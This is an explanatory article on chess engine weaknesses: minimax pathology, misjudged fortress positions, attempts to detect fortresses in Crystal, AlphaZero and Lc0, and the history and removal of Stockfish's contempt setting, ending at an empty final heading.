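Rybka's trouble came from a particular set of scores, but in the early 1980s Dana Nau, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, and other researchers studied a problem with minimax itself. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013) describes this problem, called game-tree pathology, in which searching deeper lowers the probability of choosing a correct move for a large class of games and evaluation functions. Researchers first studied it in artificial games whose final positions are randomly assigned as wins or losses.

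This can happen in a simple model where every position is either won or lost for the player to move, the player always has two moves, and the static evaluation is wrong 10% of the time, independently in each position. Let *p* be the probability that the search scores a lost position as won, and *q* the probability that it scores a won position as lost.

In a lost position, both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. The search wrongly reports a win if it misjudges either of them, so one more ply changes *p* to

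1 − (1 − *q*)².

In a won position, suppose that only one of the two moves wins. The search misses the win if it misjudges the position after the winning move and correctly rejects the other move. One more ply changes *q* to

*p* × (1 − *q*).

For small errors, the first formula roughly doubles the error and the second leaves it almost unchanged. Two plies of search therefore nearly double both error rates. If each position has *b* moves and still only one that wins, two plies multiply the error rates by about *b*.

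If both moves win in every won position, the search misses the win only when it misjudges both resulting positions, so the new *q* is *p*². For a 10% error rate that is 1%, and this improvement outweighs the doubling of the error rate in lost positions.

Now let the engine choose between a winning move and a losing one, searching the position after each and picking at random if they come out equal. It chooses the winning move with probability 1 − (*p* + *q*)/2:

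| Plies searched after the move | If won positions have one winning move | If won positions have two winning moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 83% | 97% |
| 4 | 73% | 99.7% |
| 6 | 64% | 99.99% |

The evaluation is equally accurate in both columns. Deeper search gives the engine more chances to be misled by a wrong score in the first column, but in the second the extra winning moves compensate for individual errors.

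*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) summarises a 2010 paper by Nau and colleagues that brought the competing explanations together. They found pathology most pronounced in games with many moves per position, an evaluation with few distinct values, and low local similarity, meaning that the values of nearby positions in the tree don't agree closely. The evaluation in the model's first column has only two possible scores, and its errors are unrelated from one position to the next.

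Chess has many moves per position, but it mostly lacks the other two conditions. A player who is a queen ahead is usually still a queen ahead two plies later, and often has many winning moves. Engines also score positions in hundredths of a pawn, which lets them distinguish a narrow advantage from an overwhelming one. *Research Re* makes a related point about similarity, that deeper minimax does not work very well unless the value of a position correlates strongly with the values of the positions that follow it.

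Abramson tested another suggested cause, that all wins in the artificial games occur at the same depth. In his game-playing program, minimax was pathological with an evaluation function that detected wins only at the bottom level of the tree, but not with one that detected them at various levels. Chess is closer to the second case, because checkmate can occur at almost any stage of the game and the search detects it exactly. However, Abramson's experiment used only one program, and he called it the first experimental evidence for this explanation.

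According to Anantharaman's summary of a proof by Schrüfer, quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, minimax searches beyond a certain depth do worse than shallower ones if the tree contains too many singular moves, meaning positions with only one good move. Chess has many such positions, especially in forced lines. Nau and colleagues did not find this pathology to be widespread in real games, but they found that it could occur in certain sub-games of chess.

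## Why do engines report winning scores in positions that cannot be won?

The horizon effect occurs only when a longer search would reach a loss or a gain that the engine missed. Engines also misjudge positions where there is no such change to find. In a fortress, the side with less material can hold a draw against any play because the other side's extra pieces cannot break in. Engines often score such positions as easy wins.

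*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example composed at Google DeepMind. White has pawns on e4, f5 and g6, blocked by black pawns on e5, f6 and g7. None of the six can move. White also has a light-squared bishop, which can't attack the black pawns because they all stand on dark squares. White's king can't win a pawn either, because g7 protects f6, f6 protects e5, and Black's king stays close to g7. Black draws by moving the king between f8 and e7. The position would still be a draw if White had more light-squared bishops, and one version gives White nine.

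The static evaluation counts this material correctly. At 3½ pawns per bishop, White is 3½ pawns ahead with one bishop and 31½ ahead with nine. A bishop is worth that much because an extra one usually helps to win. This bishop has nothing to attack, which a material count doesn't measure.

Searching deeper does not correct the score. Black cannot force White to give up the bishop, so White is still ahead at the end of every sensible line, and the backed-up score stays the same as the static evaluation. The position is a draw only because White can never make progress, and the search can detect this only through a repetition or the 50-move rule. White can avoid repetitions for a long time, since the king and bishop can stand on hundreds of combinations of squares, and the 50-move rule takes 100 plies to apply. *Achilles heel of Chess engines*, a 2018 Leela Chess Zero blog post, offers the guess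 that traditional engines would have to search 80 plies or more to solve fortresses.

### A queen that White should not take

In the bishop example the false score does no harm, because White has no win to miss. Guid and Bratko discuss a position where it does. They took it from an endgame manual by the grandmaster Mark Dvoretsky, and it arose in a 1970 game between Arshak Petrosian and László Hazai. Each side has a queen and eight pawns, White has a knight and Black has a bishop. Black is losing. As a last chance, Hazai offered his queen on b6, where White's knight on a4 could take it:

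1.Nxb6+ cxb6 2.h4 gxh4 3.Qd2 h3! 4.gxh3 h4

White now has a queen against a bishop, with seven pawns each. The pawns on the left and in the centre are locked, so the queen can only get in on the right. White plays 2.h4 because Black would otherwise close that side too by pushing a pawn to h4. The move opens a route for the queen through h3. Black replies 3...h3, giving up a pawn to close the route. The white pawn that captures on h3 blocks the queen, and 4...h4 fixes it there. The queen has no other way in, so the game is a draw.

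Rybka scored this final position between 6.74 and 6.80 pawns in White's favour at every search depth from 2 to 20 plies. Counting material alone gives a similar figure, because a queen is worth about 5½ pawns more than a bishop.

White should play 1.Qd2 and leave the black queen alone. White's queen then attacks the pawn on a5 diagonally, and Dvoretsky's plan adds the king and knight as attackers. The king goes through b3 to a4, and the knight goes from a4 through b2, d3 and c1 to b3. White then wins the pawn and eventually the game.

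White needs seven moves to complete this set-up, so the capture on a5 comes on the fifteenth ply at the earliest. Even an engine that found the capture would score it as a gain of one pawn, compared with almost seven for taking the queen. It would still take the queen unless it also found how the extra pawn wins the game, or scored the blocked position close to zero. According to Guid and Bratko, all the leading programs of 2012 took the queen. Petrosian, who later became a grandmaster, had also taken it.

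This differs from the horizon effect because the relevant moves fall within the search depth. Closing the position takes only eight plies, so a 20-ply search covers those moves and another twelve plies, yet it still returns the wrong score.

### When the wrong score costs nothing

In March 2017 the mathematician Roger Penrose published a position meant to show how human and computer thinking differ. White has a king and four pawns. Black has a king, a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, a material lead worth about 30 pawns. But Black's king, queen and rooks are packed together behind locked pawns on the left and can't move. The three bishops all move on dark squares, so White draws by keeping the king on light ones.

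James Tagg of the Penrose Institute said that Fritz, a popular chess program, had examined three-quarters of a billion positions and wrongly evaluated the position as a win for one side. Friedel (2017) confirmed in *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)* that engines put Black 25 to 30 pawns ahead, but found the example unconvincing because the engines defend White's position perfectly. The columnist Datta makes the same observation in *CHESS#1244*.

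The engine defends well because it only has to rank the moves correctly. White can go wrong by capturing one of the trapped rooks with a pawn, which lets Black's pieces out. The engine soon sees this in its search and scores the capture below the king moves. The king moves also score very badly, but the engine plays one of them and the game is a draw.

Friedel contrasts this with a study, a composed position, in which the false score does cost White half a point. Zahavy and colleagues credit it to William Rudolph. White has two bishops against two rooks and a bishop, with eight pawns each, and is about 6½ pawns behind. The only way to draw is to give up both bishops:

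1.Ba4+ Kxa4 2.b3+ Kb5 3.c4+ Kc6 4.d5+ Kd7 5.e6+ Kxd8 6.f5

Each pawn move but the last gives check, so Black has no time to break up the pawns. At the end, every white pawn stands directly in front of a black one, from one edge of the board to the other, and no piece can get through. White is now 13½ pawns behind by the same count. The drawing line lowers White's score by seven pawns, and Friedel reports that engines chose instead to keep the bishops, which loses the game.

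A false score affects the result only if the engine has to choose between a fortress and something else. If every available move leads to the same fortress, the error affects all their scores equally and doesn't change the engine's choice. In Petrosian's position, the false score made another move score higher than the winning move, and in Rudolph's, it kept the engine from finding the only drawing move.

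Zahavy and colleagues also varied the Penrose position and tested the variants on an online version of Stockfish, which they note was not at full strength. Stockfish recognised the draw with one black bishop instead of three, but not with two. They suggested that engines misjudge such positions once the material advantage passes some threshold. But in another of their blocked positions, adding a black rook with no legal moves made the draw easier for Stockfish to recognise, even though it increased Black's lead by five pawns. The rook took the only square Black's king could move to, which suggests that the number of pieces free to move also matters. If only one of Black's pieces can move, the search soon runs out of new positions and finds repetitions.

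### Scores that stop rising

Guid and Bratko proposed detecting fortresses by their constant score. They argue that in a really won position, the backed-up score should rise as the search gets deeper and finds further progress. In a fortress, the stronger side cannot make progress, so the score stays about the same from some depth onwards. Several moves should also have nearly the same score, since it makes no difference how the stronger side shuffles its pieces.

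They first show this in a textbook fortress where White cannot get past Black's barrier. Rybka gave its five best moves practically the same score from a depth of 9 plies onwards. The main test used 12 positions that Dvoretsky had classed as fortresses. Rybka and Houdini 1.5a, another leading program, analysed each one at depths from 2 to 20 plies. Both programs' scores levelled off in all 12. Houdini's still fluctuated slightly, but far less than scores usually change in a won position.

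Twelve out of twelve is a good result for a small sample, although a method that missed one fortress in five would still identify all twelve about 7% of the time. A more serious limitation is that every position tested was a fortress, so the test did not measure how often scores also level off in positions that one side can win. Guid and Bratko do not specify how constant a score has to be, and they leave a test on a larger set of positions to future work.

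Their own paper contains two false alarms. One is the rook endgame in which Rybka gave every won position a score of 4.92. The other is a position from Dvoretsky's book where Black seems to have an unbreakable barrier. The scores of the leading moves hardly change up to 20 plies, so the position passes the test for a fortress. But White can win by giving up two of the three remaining white pawns:

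1.g4! fxg4 2.f5!

If Black takes with the other pawn, 1...hxg4, White wins with 2.h5. On its default settings, Rybka did not recommend 1.g4 even at a depth of 30 plies. When Guid and Bratko made it calculate an exact score for every legal move, 1.g4 became its first choice at a depth of 17. The default search probably missed 1.g4 because it normally stops early on moves that begin by losing material.

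Guid and Bratko therefore added a second step for when the scores of the best moves have levelled off. The user has the engine analyse all the moves and looks for one whose score keeps rising, even if it is still low. The score of 1.g4 rose between depths 2 and 10, and the scores after both black captures kept rising. On their computer, analysing every move to a depth of 12 took less than ten seconds. They demonstrated this step on only one position, and it works only if the winning move's score rises at a depth the engine can reach.

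Some winning lines show no progress for many moves. The Leela Chess Zero post includes a 2017 composition by Árpád Rusz in which each side has seven pawns, all blocked, and White has an extra knight. White can win, but the line given starts with 18 moves in which White only repositions the king and knight, and neither side makes a capture or pawn move. On the nineteenth move, White offers the knight and wins whether or not Black takes it. An engine could therefore search 36 plies of this line without seeing any progress.

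People make the same mistake. Miguel Illescas, a Spanish grandmaster who had worked on IBM's chess machine Deep Blue, sent Friedel a fortress study he had composed. In his first version, from 2006, he believed that White could draw, but then he found a move that lets Black's rook get through. He also told Friedel that he had suggested much the same test to a colleague years earlier. If several of the best moves have exactly the same score and it stays stable, he said, there is no win.

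One of Friedel's readers drew the opposite conclusion from such cases. He thought positions that only look like fortresses are probably much more common than real ones, so an engine that scores them all as wins errs in the right direction. Nobody has counted them, but a made-up example shows why the proportion matters. Suppose that among 10,000 positions where an engine reports a large advantage, 100 are fortresses and the rest are won. A test that detects all 100 fortresses but also flags 5% of the won positions will raise 495 false alarms, so about five out of six alarms will be wrong. An engine that acted on these alarms would avoid many winning lines.

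### Why developers leave the fault in place

Illescas thought that programmers either weren't interested in something "so unlikely to happen" or were lazy. Friedel's readers offered another explanation, that checking for fortresses would slow an engine down. Two of them disagreed about how much, though neither had measured it. One guessed that the check would use 1 to 5% of the engine's computing time to improve 0.001% of positions. The other replied that it would take almost no time.

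Speed alone does not fully explain these scores. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), the neural network that Stockfish adopted in 2020 almost halved the engine's search depth, yet the engine became stronger. Its developers will accept a large loss of speed if the engine wins more games as a result.

Stockfish's developers test proposed changes with a system called Fishtest, which plays thousands of games between the new version and the old one. In the notes for version 17.1, the team calls the reliable supply of testing resources key to the engine's progress. Selecting changes by results has worked very well. The original version had an estimated Elo of 2747, and *PAWN* (2026) puts version 18 at 3692.

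But correct scores in rare positions have little effect on the results of this method. Suppose recognising fortresses gains an engine half a point in one game out of a thousand. Its expected score rises by 0.0005, which is about 0.35 Elo. If 70% of the games are drawn, a difference that small exceeds twice the statistical error only after about 1.2 million games. Any loss of strength from the added code must be smaller than this gain, or the change will fail the test even though it works as intended.

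Tsvetkov acknowledged this in *Endgame fortress handling*, a forum thread from about 2014, when he proposed a new rule. In a late endgame, an engine should declare a draw if its score is above three pawns and hasn't improved by more than half a pawn over the last ten moves. He expected the rule to gain no Elo and perhaps lose up to half a point, since by then the engine is already in the fortress and a correct score doesn't help it win. He mainly wanted the play to look less foolish. He thought the rule might gain Elo if the engine also applied it during the search, because it could then avoid fortresses before reaching them.

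Tsvetkov couldn't think of any exceptions in late endgames and asked the other participants for one. Rusz's position looks like an exception, if the engine scores the extra knight at more than three pawns and its search misses the sacrifice. One of Tsvetkov's own examples may be another. He had listed it among the draws the rule would detect, but later in the thread he noticed that White's queen might be able to break in.

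It is also unclear how often fortresses decide games. One of Friedel's readers called endgames of this type "far from uncommon", while another estimated that such positions make up 0.00001% of all chess positions. The second figure may be close to the truth, but fortresses could still be more common in actual games, because good players steer for them when they are losing. In 2020, Louis Zulli, posting as zullil in *Funny fortress position*, argued that searches from early middlegame positions now routinely end in simplified endgames, and that wrong scores for these endgames were the greatest remaining weakness of engines. He presented this as an opinion and gave no figures. If he is right, fortresses affect an engine's choices in many games where none appears on the board.

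### Shrinking the score

A participant in Tsvetkov's thread recalled a Stockfish patch that gradually reduced the score if 30 moves passed without a capture or pawn move. Tsvetkov said the patch failed its test because it also applied to middlegames, where one side may manoeuvre for a long time before a pawn move opens the position.

This reduction uses the same count as the 50-move rule. A simple version multiplies the score by 1 − *n*/100, where *n* is the number of plies since the last capture or pawn move, so the score falls smoothly, reaching zero when the game becomes a draw. In a fortress, an engine would report a steadily smaller advantage and would tend to favor pawn moves and captures, which restart the count.

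This comes too late to help White in Petrosian's position. The last pawn move, 4...h4, is the eighth ply of the line, so *n* is only 12 at the end of a 20-ply search. The score falls from 6.8 to about 6.0, and White still takes the queen. If the alternative scored +2, taking the queen would look worse only after *n* reached 71, which requires a 79-ply search. The Leela Chess Zero post gives a similar figure, 80 plies, but no calculation.

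H. G. Muller objected in the same thread to any method that needs a 20-ply search to recognise a draw. He thought the static evaluation could detect most of Tsvetkov's examples immediately from features that engines already calculate, such as a trapped king, more than six interlocked pawns, or an advantage that consists almost entirely of one piece. These features would only trigger a closer check, so the engine would seldom have to spend time on it. If nearly all of White's material is a queen, for instance, the engine could check whether Black has any unprotected pieces for the queen to take. Tsvetkov had already argued that there are too many kinds of fortress to describe them all in an evaluation.

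Engines differed in how well they handled simple cases. Another participant had given 45 of them one second each on eight small endgames, with full marks for a score within half a pawn of zero. Fire 4 came first with 67%. A development version of Stockfish from December 2014 was eighth with 37%, and the last engine got less than 1%. All eight positions have six pieces or fewer, so an engine with Syzygy tablebases would now score them correctly, but it would still have to rely on its own evaluation for larger fortresses.

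### Engines built to recognise fortresses

Joseph Ellis worked on this problem in Crystal, an engine derived from Stockfish. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Crystal*, he first published it in August 2019, and it includes code for detecting fortresses. It also prunes the search less aggressively where Stockfish occasionally overlooks something important.

Ellis explained part of the method in Zulli's thread. When a line only shuffles pieces and returns to an earlier position, Crystal continues the search instead of stopping at an ordinary static evaluation. In the line it rates best for both sides, it continues until the cycle is resolved. In other lines, it does this only at shallow depths, because the extra search would take too long. The code also changes the static evaluation.

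The thread includes an example from a game that Stockfish played against itself in 2010. White has a queen and four pawns against a rook, a bishop and three pawns, but cannot get past Black's pieces. Stockfish showed about +4 for White. Black Diamond, another Stockfish derivative that uses Ellis's code, also evaluated White as more than three pawns ahead at first. At a depth of 15 plies, after a fifth of a second, its evaluation changed to 0.00 and stayed there.

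Zulli doubted that this would help when a fortress first appears at the end of a long middlegame search, where little time remains to examine it. Ellis replied that Crystal extends the search at those points, though he acknowledged that such extensions have limits.

In a position from the Leela Chess Zero post, Black can reach the same fortress arrangement of pieces and pawns only by giving up a rook for a knight with 95...Rxa4+. If Black plays 95...Ke8 instead, White wins. On material alone, Black is roughly level before the sacrifice and about 1½ pawns behind after it. An engine that scores the resulting position as +4 for White has no reason to choose the sacrifice.

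Other programmers have modified Crystal in turn. Chess Engines Diary's *Chess egnine* (2022) describes Crystallite, a variant that supposedly recognises fortresses better than Crystal, but gives no test results.

Zahavy and colleagues did test Crystal. They assembled 53 positions, mostly fortresses and other blocked draws, with a few wins and losses as variations. An engine solved a position if its score after searching was close to the true result. They call this the Penrose set, and they gave each engine two different time limits:

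| Engine | Solved in 2 minutes | Solved in 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 30.4% | 32.2% |
| Stockfish 15 | 42.3% | 56.6% |
| Crystal 4.1 | 54.5% | 58.5% |

Crystal solved about six more positions than Stockfish 15 with two minutes per position, but only one more with 20 minutes, so Ellis's code seems mainly to save time, at least on this set. The extra 18 minutes helped Stockfish 15 considerably, which shows that a longer search can solve some fortresses, presumably those in which few pieces can move. Even with 20 minutes, though, Stockfish 15 got 23 of the 53 positions wrong. Many of the positions are variations on the same few ideas, and some were composed to mislead engines, so we can't use these results to estimate how often an engine would misjudge a fortress in ordinary games.

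### Learning to recognise a fortress

The 2018 post reported that Lc0 handled fortresses as badly as traditional engines and perhaps shuffled its pieces even more. Its author hoped that more training games would help. Guid and Bratko thought that Monte Carlo tree search might detect fortresses. In its original form, this search plays many random games from a position to the end and counts the results, and random games from a fortress would often be draws. Lc0's version relies on its network's estimates instead of playing games to the end.

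Zahavy and colleagues tested this idea with AlphaZero. A version that had trained only on normal games solved 3.64% of the Penrose set. They then started half of its training games from puzzle positions, including these 53, without telling it the solutions. After that it solved 96.23%. (Elsewhere the paper gives a figure of about 41% for the normally trained version. It mentions two different limits for how close a score must be to count as correct, which may explain the discrepancy.)

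Positions are much easier to solve after training on them, so the researchers also tested AlphaZero on positions they had kept out of training. When they trained it on 36 randomly chosen positions and tested it on the other 17, it solved 15, but most of those 17 closely resembled positions in the training set. When they instead held back the original Penrose position and all its variations, it solved only 2 of 17. AlphaZero had learned to recognise particular kinds of blocked position, but this barely carried over to a new kind.

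The result on the full set reached 100% when some of the training games also started with the 50-move count already at 20, 40, 60 or 80 plies. AlphaZero reached the draw sooner in those games, which made it easier to learn that shuffling pieces in these positions makes no progress. Like the Stockfish patch, this method uses the 50-move count, but the network learns for itself when a high count indicates a draw.

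More recent Lc0 networks have learned about some fortresses from normal games. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) trained transformers, the type of network also used in large language models. One of their networks played for Lc0 in a computer tournament against Stockfish. Lc0 had a lost position but built a fortress and drew. Stockfish gave itself a score of +7 after searching 11 billion positions. Its score stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves, although a score that high normally means a nearly certain win.

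Monroe and Chalmers then gave a position from this game to their largest network, without any search. It assigned a probability of 92.8% to the only drawing move, a quiet king move to g7. It gave a 76.3% chance of a draw and a 21.5% chance of a loss, so its assessment was largely correct but not certain. They chose the game to illustrate a strength of their own networks, and they do not report how often these networks recognise fortresses or wrongly identify them. Still, the game is a documented case in which the fault lost Stockfish half a point.

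The tests on the Penrose set stop at Stockfish 15, and there seem to be no published figures for Stockfish 18 or 19, or for Lc0's 2025 and 2026 networks, on the same positions. Stockfish 19 may have learned to recognise some fortresses from the Leela network that rescored its training positions. But Stockfish's own network has to be small enough to run at every position in a fast search, and AlphaZero's result on unfamiliar fortresses suggests that such knowledge doesn't transfer easily even within a single large network.

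## How did Stockfish make itself avoid draws, and why was the setting removed?

Stockfish's developers used contempt to make its score inaccurate on purpose, whereas they never meant it to overrate fortresses. They did so because an accurate score can lead a strong engine to score fewer points. The static evaluation doesn't depend on who is playing, so it gives a level middlegame 0.00, the same score as a draw by repetition. But by the Elo formula, an engine rated 130 points above its opponent has an expected score of 0.68 from a level game, and the repetition is worth only 0.5.

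### A penalty for draws

Costalba (2012), in *Dev Builds » 20121005-0628*, described Stockfish's first version of contempt as "very crude and very basic". When the search reached a draw by repetition or under the 50-move rule, it returned a negative score instead of zero. The user set this penalty in centipawns. A negative setting rewarded draws, and the default of zero left their scores unchanged.

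Suppose that White is slightly worse, and can either repeat moves or play on in a position that scores −0.15:

| | Repeat moves | Play on | Engine's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contempt 0 | 0.00 | −0.15 | repeat |
| Contempt 20 | −0.20 | −0.15 | play on |

With contempt 20, the engine avoids a draw whenever it can keep its score above −0.20. Whether this is wise depends on the opponent. Against an equal one, an engine that plays on with a negative score gives up a certain draw for a position it is more likely to lose than win.

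A day later, Costalba (2012), in *Fix Contempt Factor implementation*, corrected the penalty so that it always counted against the side to move at the root, which is the engine's own side in a game, and no longer applied when someone used the engine for analysis.

Games by other programs had shown that a draw score could be too low or too high. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Contempt Factor* warns that avoiding a draw under the 50-move rule can be dangerous, and cites a game between the programs HIARCS and Alaric. In 1990 the program Échec seems to have valued a repetition at about +4 pawns, and it drew a game it had almost won.

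The 2012 version also acted too late, because its penalty applied only where the search reached an actual draw. If White exchanges most of the pieces and enters a level endgame that neither side can expect to win, the static evaluation is still about 0.00, so no penalty applies. By the time the search finds a repetition, every other move may lead to a draw as well. In the forum thread *Stockfish no longer has contempt* (Birchfield, 2021), a programmer who posts as syzygy wrote that changing only the draw score "has never worked well".

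### A bonus for keeping the pieces on

The tenth season of TCEC prompted the Stockfish team to try a better approach. According to Nicolet (2017), in *Dev Builds » 20171205-0625*, the strongest programs there used contempt to stay in complicated middlegames when slightly worse, even at some risk, instead of simplifying into drawn endgames.

The new version changed the static evaluation itself. Stockfish then calculated two scores for each position, a middlegame score *M* and an endgame score *E*, and took a weighted average:

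static evaluation = *f* × *M* + (1 − *f*) × *E*

The weight *f* is 1 when nearly all the pieces are on the board and falls to 0 as they come off. Oliver Roese explains in a 2018 thread, *To analysis.sesse.net owner*, that contempt added a bonus to the middlegame score and half as much to the endgame score. If the bonus is *c*, the static evaluation rises by

*c* × (1 + *f*)/2.

The engine therefore credited its own side with the full *c* in a middlegame and with half of it in a bare endgame. An actual draw still scored zero. With *c* at 20 centipawns, three made-up continuations would compare like this:

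| Continuation | Usual score | Bonus | Score with contempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all the pieces (*f* = 1) | −0.05 | +0.20 | +0.15 |
| Exchange into a level endgame (*f* = 0) | 0.00 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Repeat moves | 0.00 | none | 0.00 |

With contempt, keeping the pieces goes from the lowest-scoring option to the highest. The engine will accept a score up to *c*/2 lower to avoid an exchange into an endgame, and up to *c* lower to avoid an immediate repetition.

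The bonus improved on the 2012 penalty because it shrank as pieces were captured. With a constant bonus, the engine would have played exactly as it did with the penalty, since raising every score except draws by 20 centipawns ranks the moves in the same order as lowering draws by 20. Syzygy argued that being the stronger player is worth more while a lot of material is still on the board, and worth nothing in a dead draw.

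With contempt at zero, the new code played about as well as the old. It won 15,089 games against the previous version, lost 15,075 and drew 53,196. The team then played both versions against the older, weaker Stockfish 7 for 20,000 games each. The standard version finished 121.2 Elo ahead, and the new one with contempt 40 finished 154.11 ahead. These leads correspond to expected scores of 66.8% and 70.8%. The difference is four points per hundred games, which is very unlikely to be luck over so many games.

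A less accurate score had won more games. At contempt 40, Stockfish could overrate its position by as much as 0.4 pawns, and it did better against this opponent because of it. The bonus did stand for something real, though. Stockfish 7 made more mistakes, and a complicated position gave it more opportunities to make them. So the shifted score was a worse estimate of the position between equal players, but it made a rough allowance for a weaker opponent. (Leela Chess Zero later added a version of contempt based on the difference between the players' ratings.)

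### Choosing a default

Stockfish needed a default contempt setting even though the best value depended on the opponent. *Dev Builds » 20180123-1326* (Nicolet, 2018), the note that introduced the default, reports that the gain against Stockfish 7 rose with contempt, from nothing at 0 to 30 Elo at 40. One reason to choose a small value despite these results was that people also used Stockfish to prepare openings, analyse games on websites and play against humans. Another was that the opponents in many engine tournaments were stronger than Stockfish 7.

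The developers tested contempt values of 10, 15, 20 and 25 to check whether they made Stockfish weaker against its current version. Only 25 failed, so they made 20, the highest value that passed, the default in January 2018.

Each test compared two hypotheses, that the new setting was 3 Elo worse and that it was 1 Elo better, and stopped when the results were about 19 times as likely under one as under the other. A setting that made the engine 1 Elo weaker, halfway between the two, would pass about half the time. The tests therefore show that contempt 20 weakened Stockfish little or not at all against an equal opponent, but they don't show exactly where the limit lies between 20 and 25.

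In a slower match of 8,521 games, contempt 20 even finished 2.28 Elo ahead of contempt 0. The margin of error was 3.7 Elo, so this was only weak evidence of an advantage, but it was surprising because an engine playing itself has no weaker opponent to exploit.

In February the developers found stronger evidence that a distorted score could help against an equal. Cardanobile (2018), in *Dev Builds » 20180209-1807*, made the setting depend on the engine's current score at the root:

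contempt = base + adjustment

The base contempt was 18 centipawns. The adjustment rose with the score, from −20 when Stockfish was two pawns or more behind to +20 when it was two or more ahead, so the total ranged from −2 to 38. The setting therefore favoured keeping pieces on the board more strongly when Stockfish was winning, and had almost no effect when it was clearly losing. The new version won 24,614 and lost 23,938 of 110,052 fast games against the old one, and also passed a slower test. A further slow match gave it a lead of 1.45 Elo with a margin of error of 2.9, so the gain was probably small.

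In March the developers replaced the straight-line adjustment with an S-shaped curve and lowered the base to 12. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20180304-1555* (2018) reports that the same change with a base of 0 failed its first test. It also reports that draws in games between nearly identical versions rose from 56% to 59%, which made the developers' tests less sensitive because they relied on such games to detect small improvements.

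The default was back up to 21 by June, and in November it rose to 24. Vizvezdenec (2018), in *Dev Builds » 20181119-0847*, gives the purpose as "to top the rating lists and get more interesting middle play". The default was also raised because a setting of 21 had less effect than before. Stockfish converted contempt into its internal units using a pawn's endgame value, which the developers had recently reduced.

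The team tested both values in 40,000 games each against Stockfish 9:

| Contempt | Wins | Draws | Losses | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 9,487 | 26,932 | 3,581 | 51.68 |
| 24 | 9,759 | 26,448 | 3,793 | 52.21 |

The higher setting produced 484 fewer draws, with 272 more wins and 212 more losses. Against an opponent this strong, the net gain was only 30 points in 40,000 games, well within the margin of error.

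The developers also changed the score of an actual draw, for a different reason. In October 2018, VandeVondele added a random amount of at most one internal unit each time the search scored a draw (*Dev Builds » 20181014-1833*, 2018). In a position with many possible repetitions, the search had tended to settle on one of them and failed to detect that the position was lost. The small differences between draws made it explore other lines, and it quickly solved an example from a TCEC game that the previous version had misjudged.

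### One score for two purposes

People who analysed their games with Stockfish liked contempt less. In a match, the side to move at the root is always the engine's own side, so contempt favours the same player throughout. When somebody steps through a game with the engine running, the side to move changes with every move, and so does the side that gets the bonus. In an example Syzygy gave with contempt at 0.20, if White is really ahead by 1.00, the engine shows about +1.20 on White's turn and about +0.80 on Black's.

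Within days of the new default, Uski complained in *New Stockfish contempt* that Stockfish showed −0.11 after the opening move 1.e4, as if White were already behind. Another participant explained that Black was receiving a bonus of 0.20 because it was Black's turn, and that the true score without it was +0.09. Defenders of the setting argued that only the moves mattered and that contempt helped the engine find better ones. In the later thread, Dann Corbit said he didn't care what an engine did with its score during a match, but he called the bonus "a quarter pawn lie" when the engine was used for analysis.

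Subtracting the bonus before showing the score would not reliably correct it, because the bonus depends on how many pieces remain at the end of the line the engine rates best. If that line ends in a repetition, the score contains no bonus, so subtracting one would make a true draw appear as −0.20. Roese added that contempt also changes which lines the engine searches, so subtracting the bonus would not always give the score the engine would have shown without contempt.

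The developers responded in April 2018 by adding an option to control contempt during analysis. *Dev Builds » 20180418-1549* (syzygy1, 2018) lists its four values. "White" and "Black" always gave the bonus to one side, "Off" removed it, and "Both" let it alternate as before. None of these values affected play in matches.

The option solved the problem only for people who knew about it, because the default was "Both" (Berkepeis, 2018, *which "setoption name" types are compiled in SF ?*). Komodo, a rival engine, by contrast switched contempt off during analysis unless the user asked for it, and then kept it on a fixed side. A participant in Uski's thread pointed out another advantage of Komodo's approach. Engines store the scores of positions they have already searched, so a bonus that changes sides fills the memory with contradictory scores.

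The owner of a website that showed Stockfish's analysis of live games had missed the change. He noticed the scores swinging up and down but attributed this to the horizon effect. He learned that contempt was the cause only when readers complained in late 2018, and then he turned it off.

Users also blamed contempt for more than it could explain. In *Stockfish 10 problem of evaluation*, a player reported that Stockfish 10 gave 0.71 for a position that Stockfish 9 had scored at 0.50. A reply pointed out that the default contempt had risen from 20 to 24, but this increase accounts for only 4 of the 21 centipawns. The adjustment for the current score may explain some of the rest, since Roese says it could by then reach about three-quarters of a pawn.

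### Why the developers gave up

The case for the default contempt of 24 weakened as Stockfish improved. In October 2019 the developers accepted a change that made the engine stronger at contempt 0 but left its strength at 24 unchanged. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20191031-1605* (2019) concludes that the default should be tested again and perhaps lowered. The rule had been to use the highest value that did no worse than 0, and the change made 0 harder to match.

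Stockfish added a neural network in August 2020. Nicolet (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20210621-2058*, wrote that the team had "tried quite hard" to make contempt work with it, "but nothing really worked". By June 2021 the contempt setting affected only the old handwritten evaluation, and the developers removed the option that month. They kept the part that varied with the current score and renamed it "trend".

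The version without the contempt option played 72,904 fast games against the previous version, winning 6,228 and losing 6,175. It also passed a test with slower games, 93% of which were draws. These results show that removing the option did not weaken Stockfish against a nearly identical opponent. They do not measure how much contempt had helped against weaker engines, which was its original purpose.

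The reason contempt failed with the network is less clear. Syzygy first argued that the two were incompatible, because the network produces a single score and contempt needed separate middlegame and endgame scores. He withdrew the argument later in the same thread. The two bonuses combine into one amount, *c* × (1 + *f*)/2, which a program can add to any evaluation. He then found a test where someone seemed to have tried this, without a clear effect. Another participant reported that contempt still worked in Komodo Dragon, which also used a neural network. The failure therefore seems to have been specific to Stockfish, and neither the change note nor the thread explains it.

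The removal reopened the argument about what the score was for. Birchfield compared the old default to a coach who overrates White's position whenever it is White's turn and Black's position whenever it is Black's. Birchfield argued that most people used Stockfish to analyse their own games on websites, often with no way to change the setting. Brian Smith replied that contempt was meant to win points from weaker opponents and had never been meant to be accurate. Syzygy added that the websites could easily have set contempt to zero. Birchfield answered with a link to an article on the default effect, people's tendency to keep whatever setting they are given.

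### What replaced contempt

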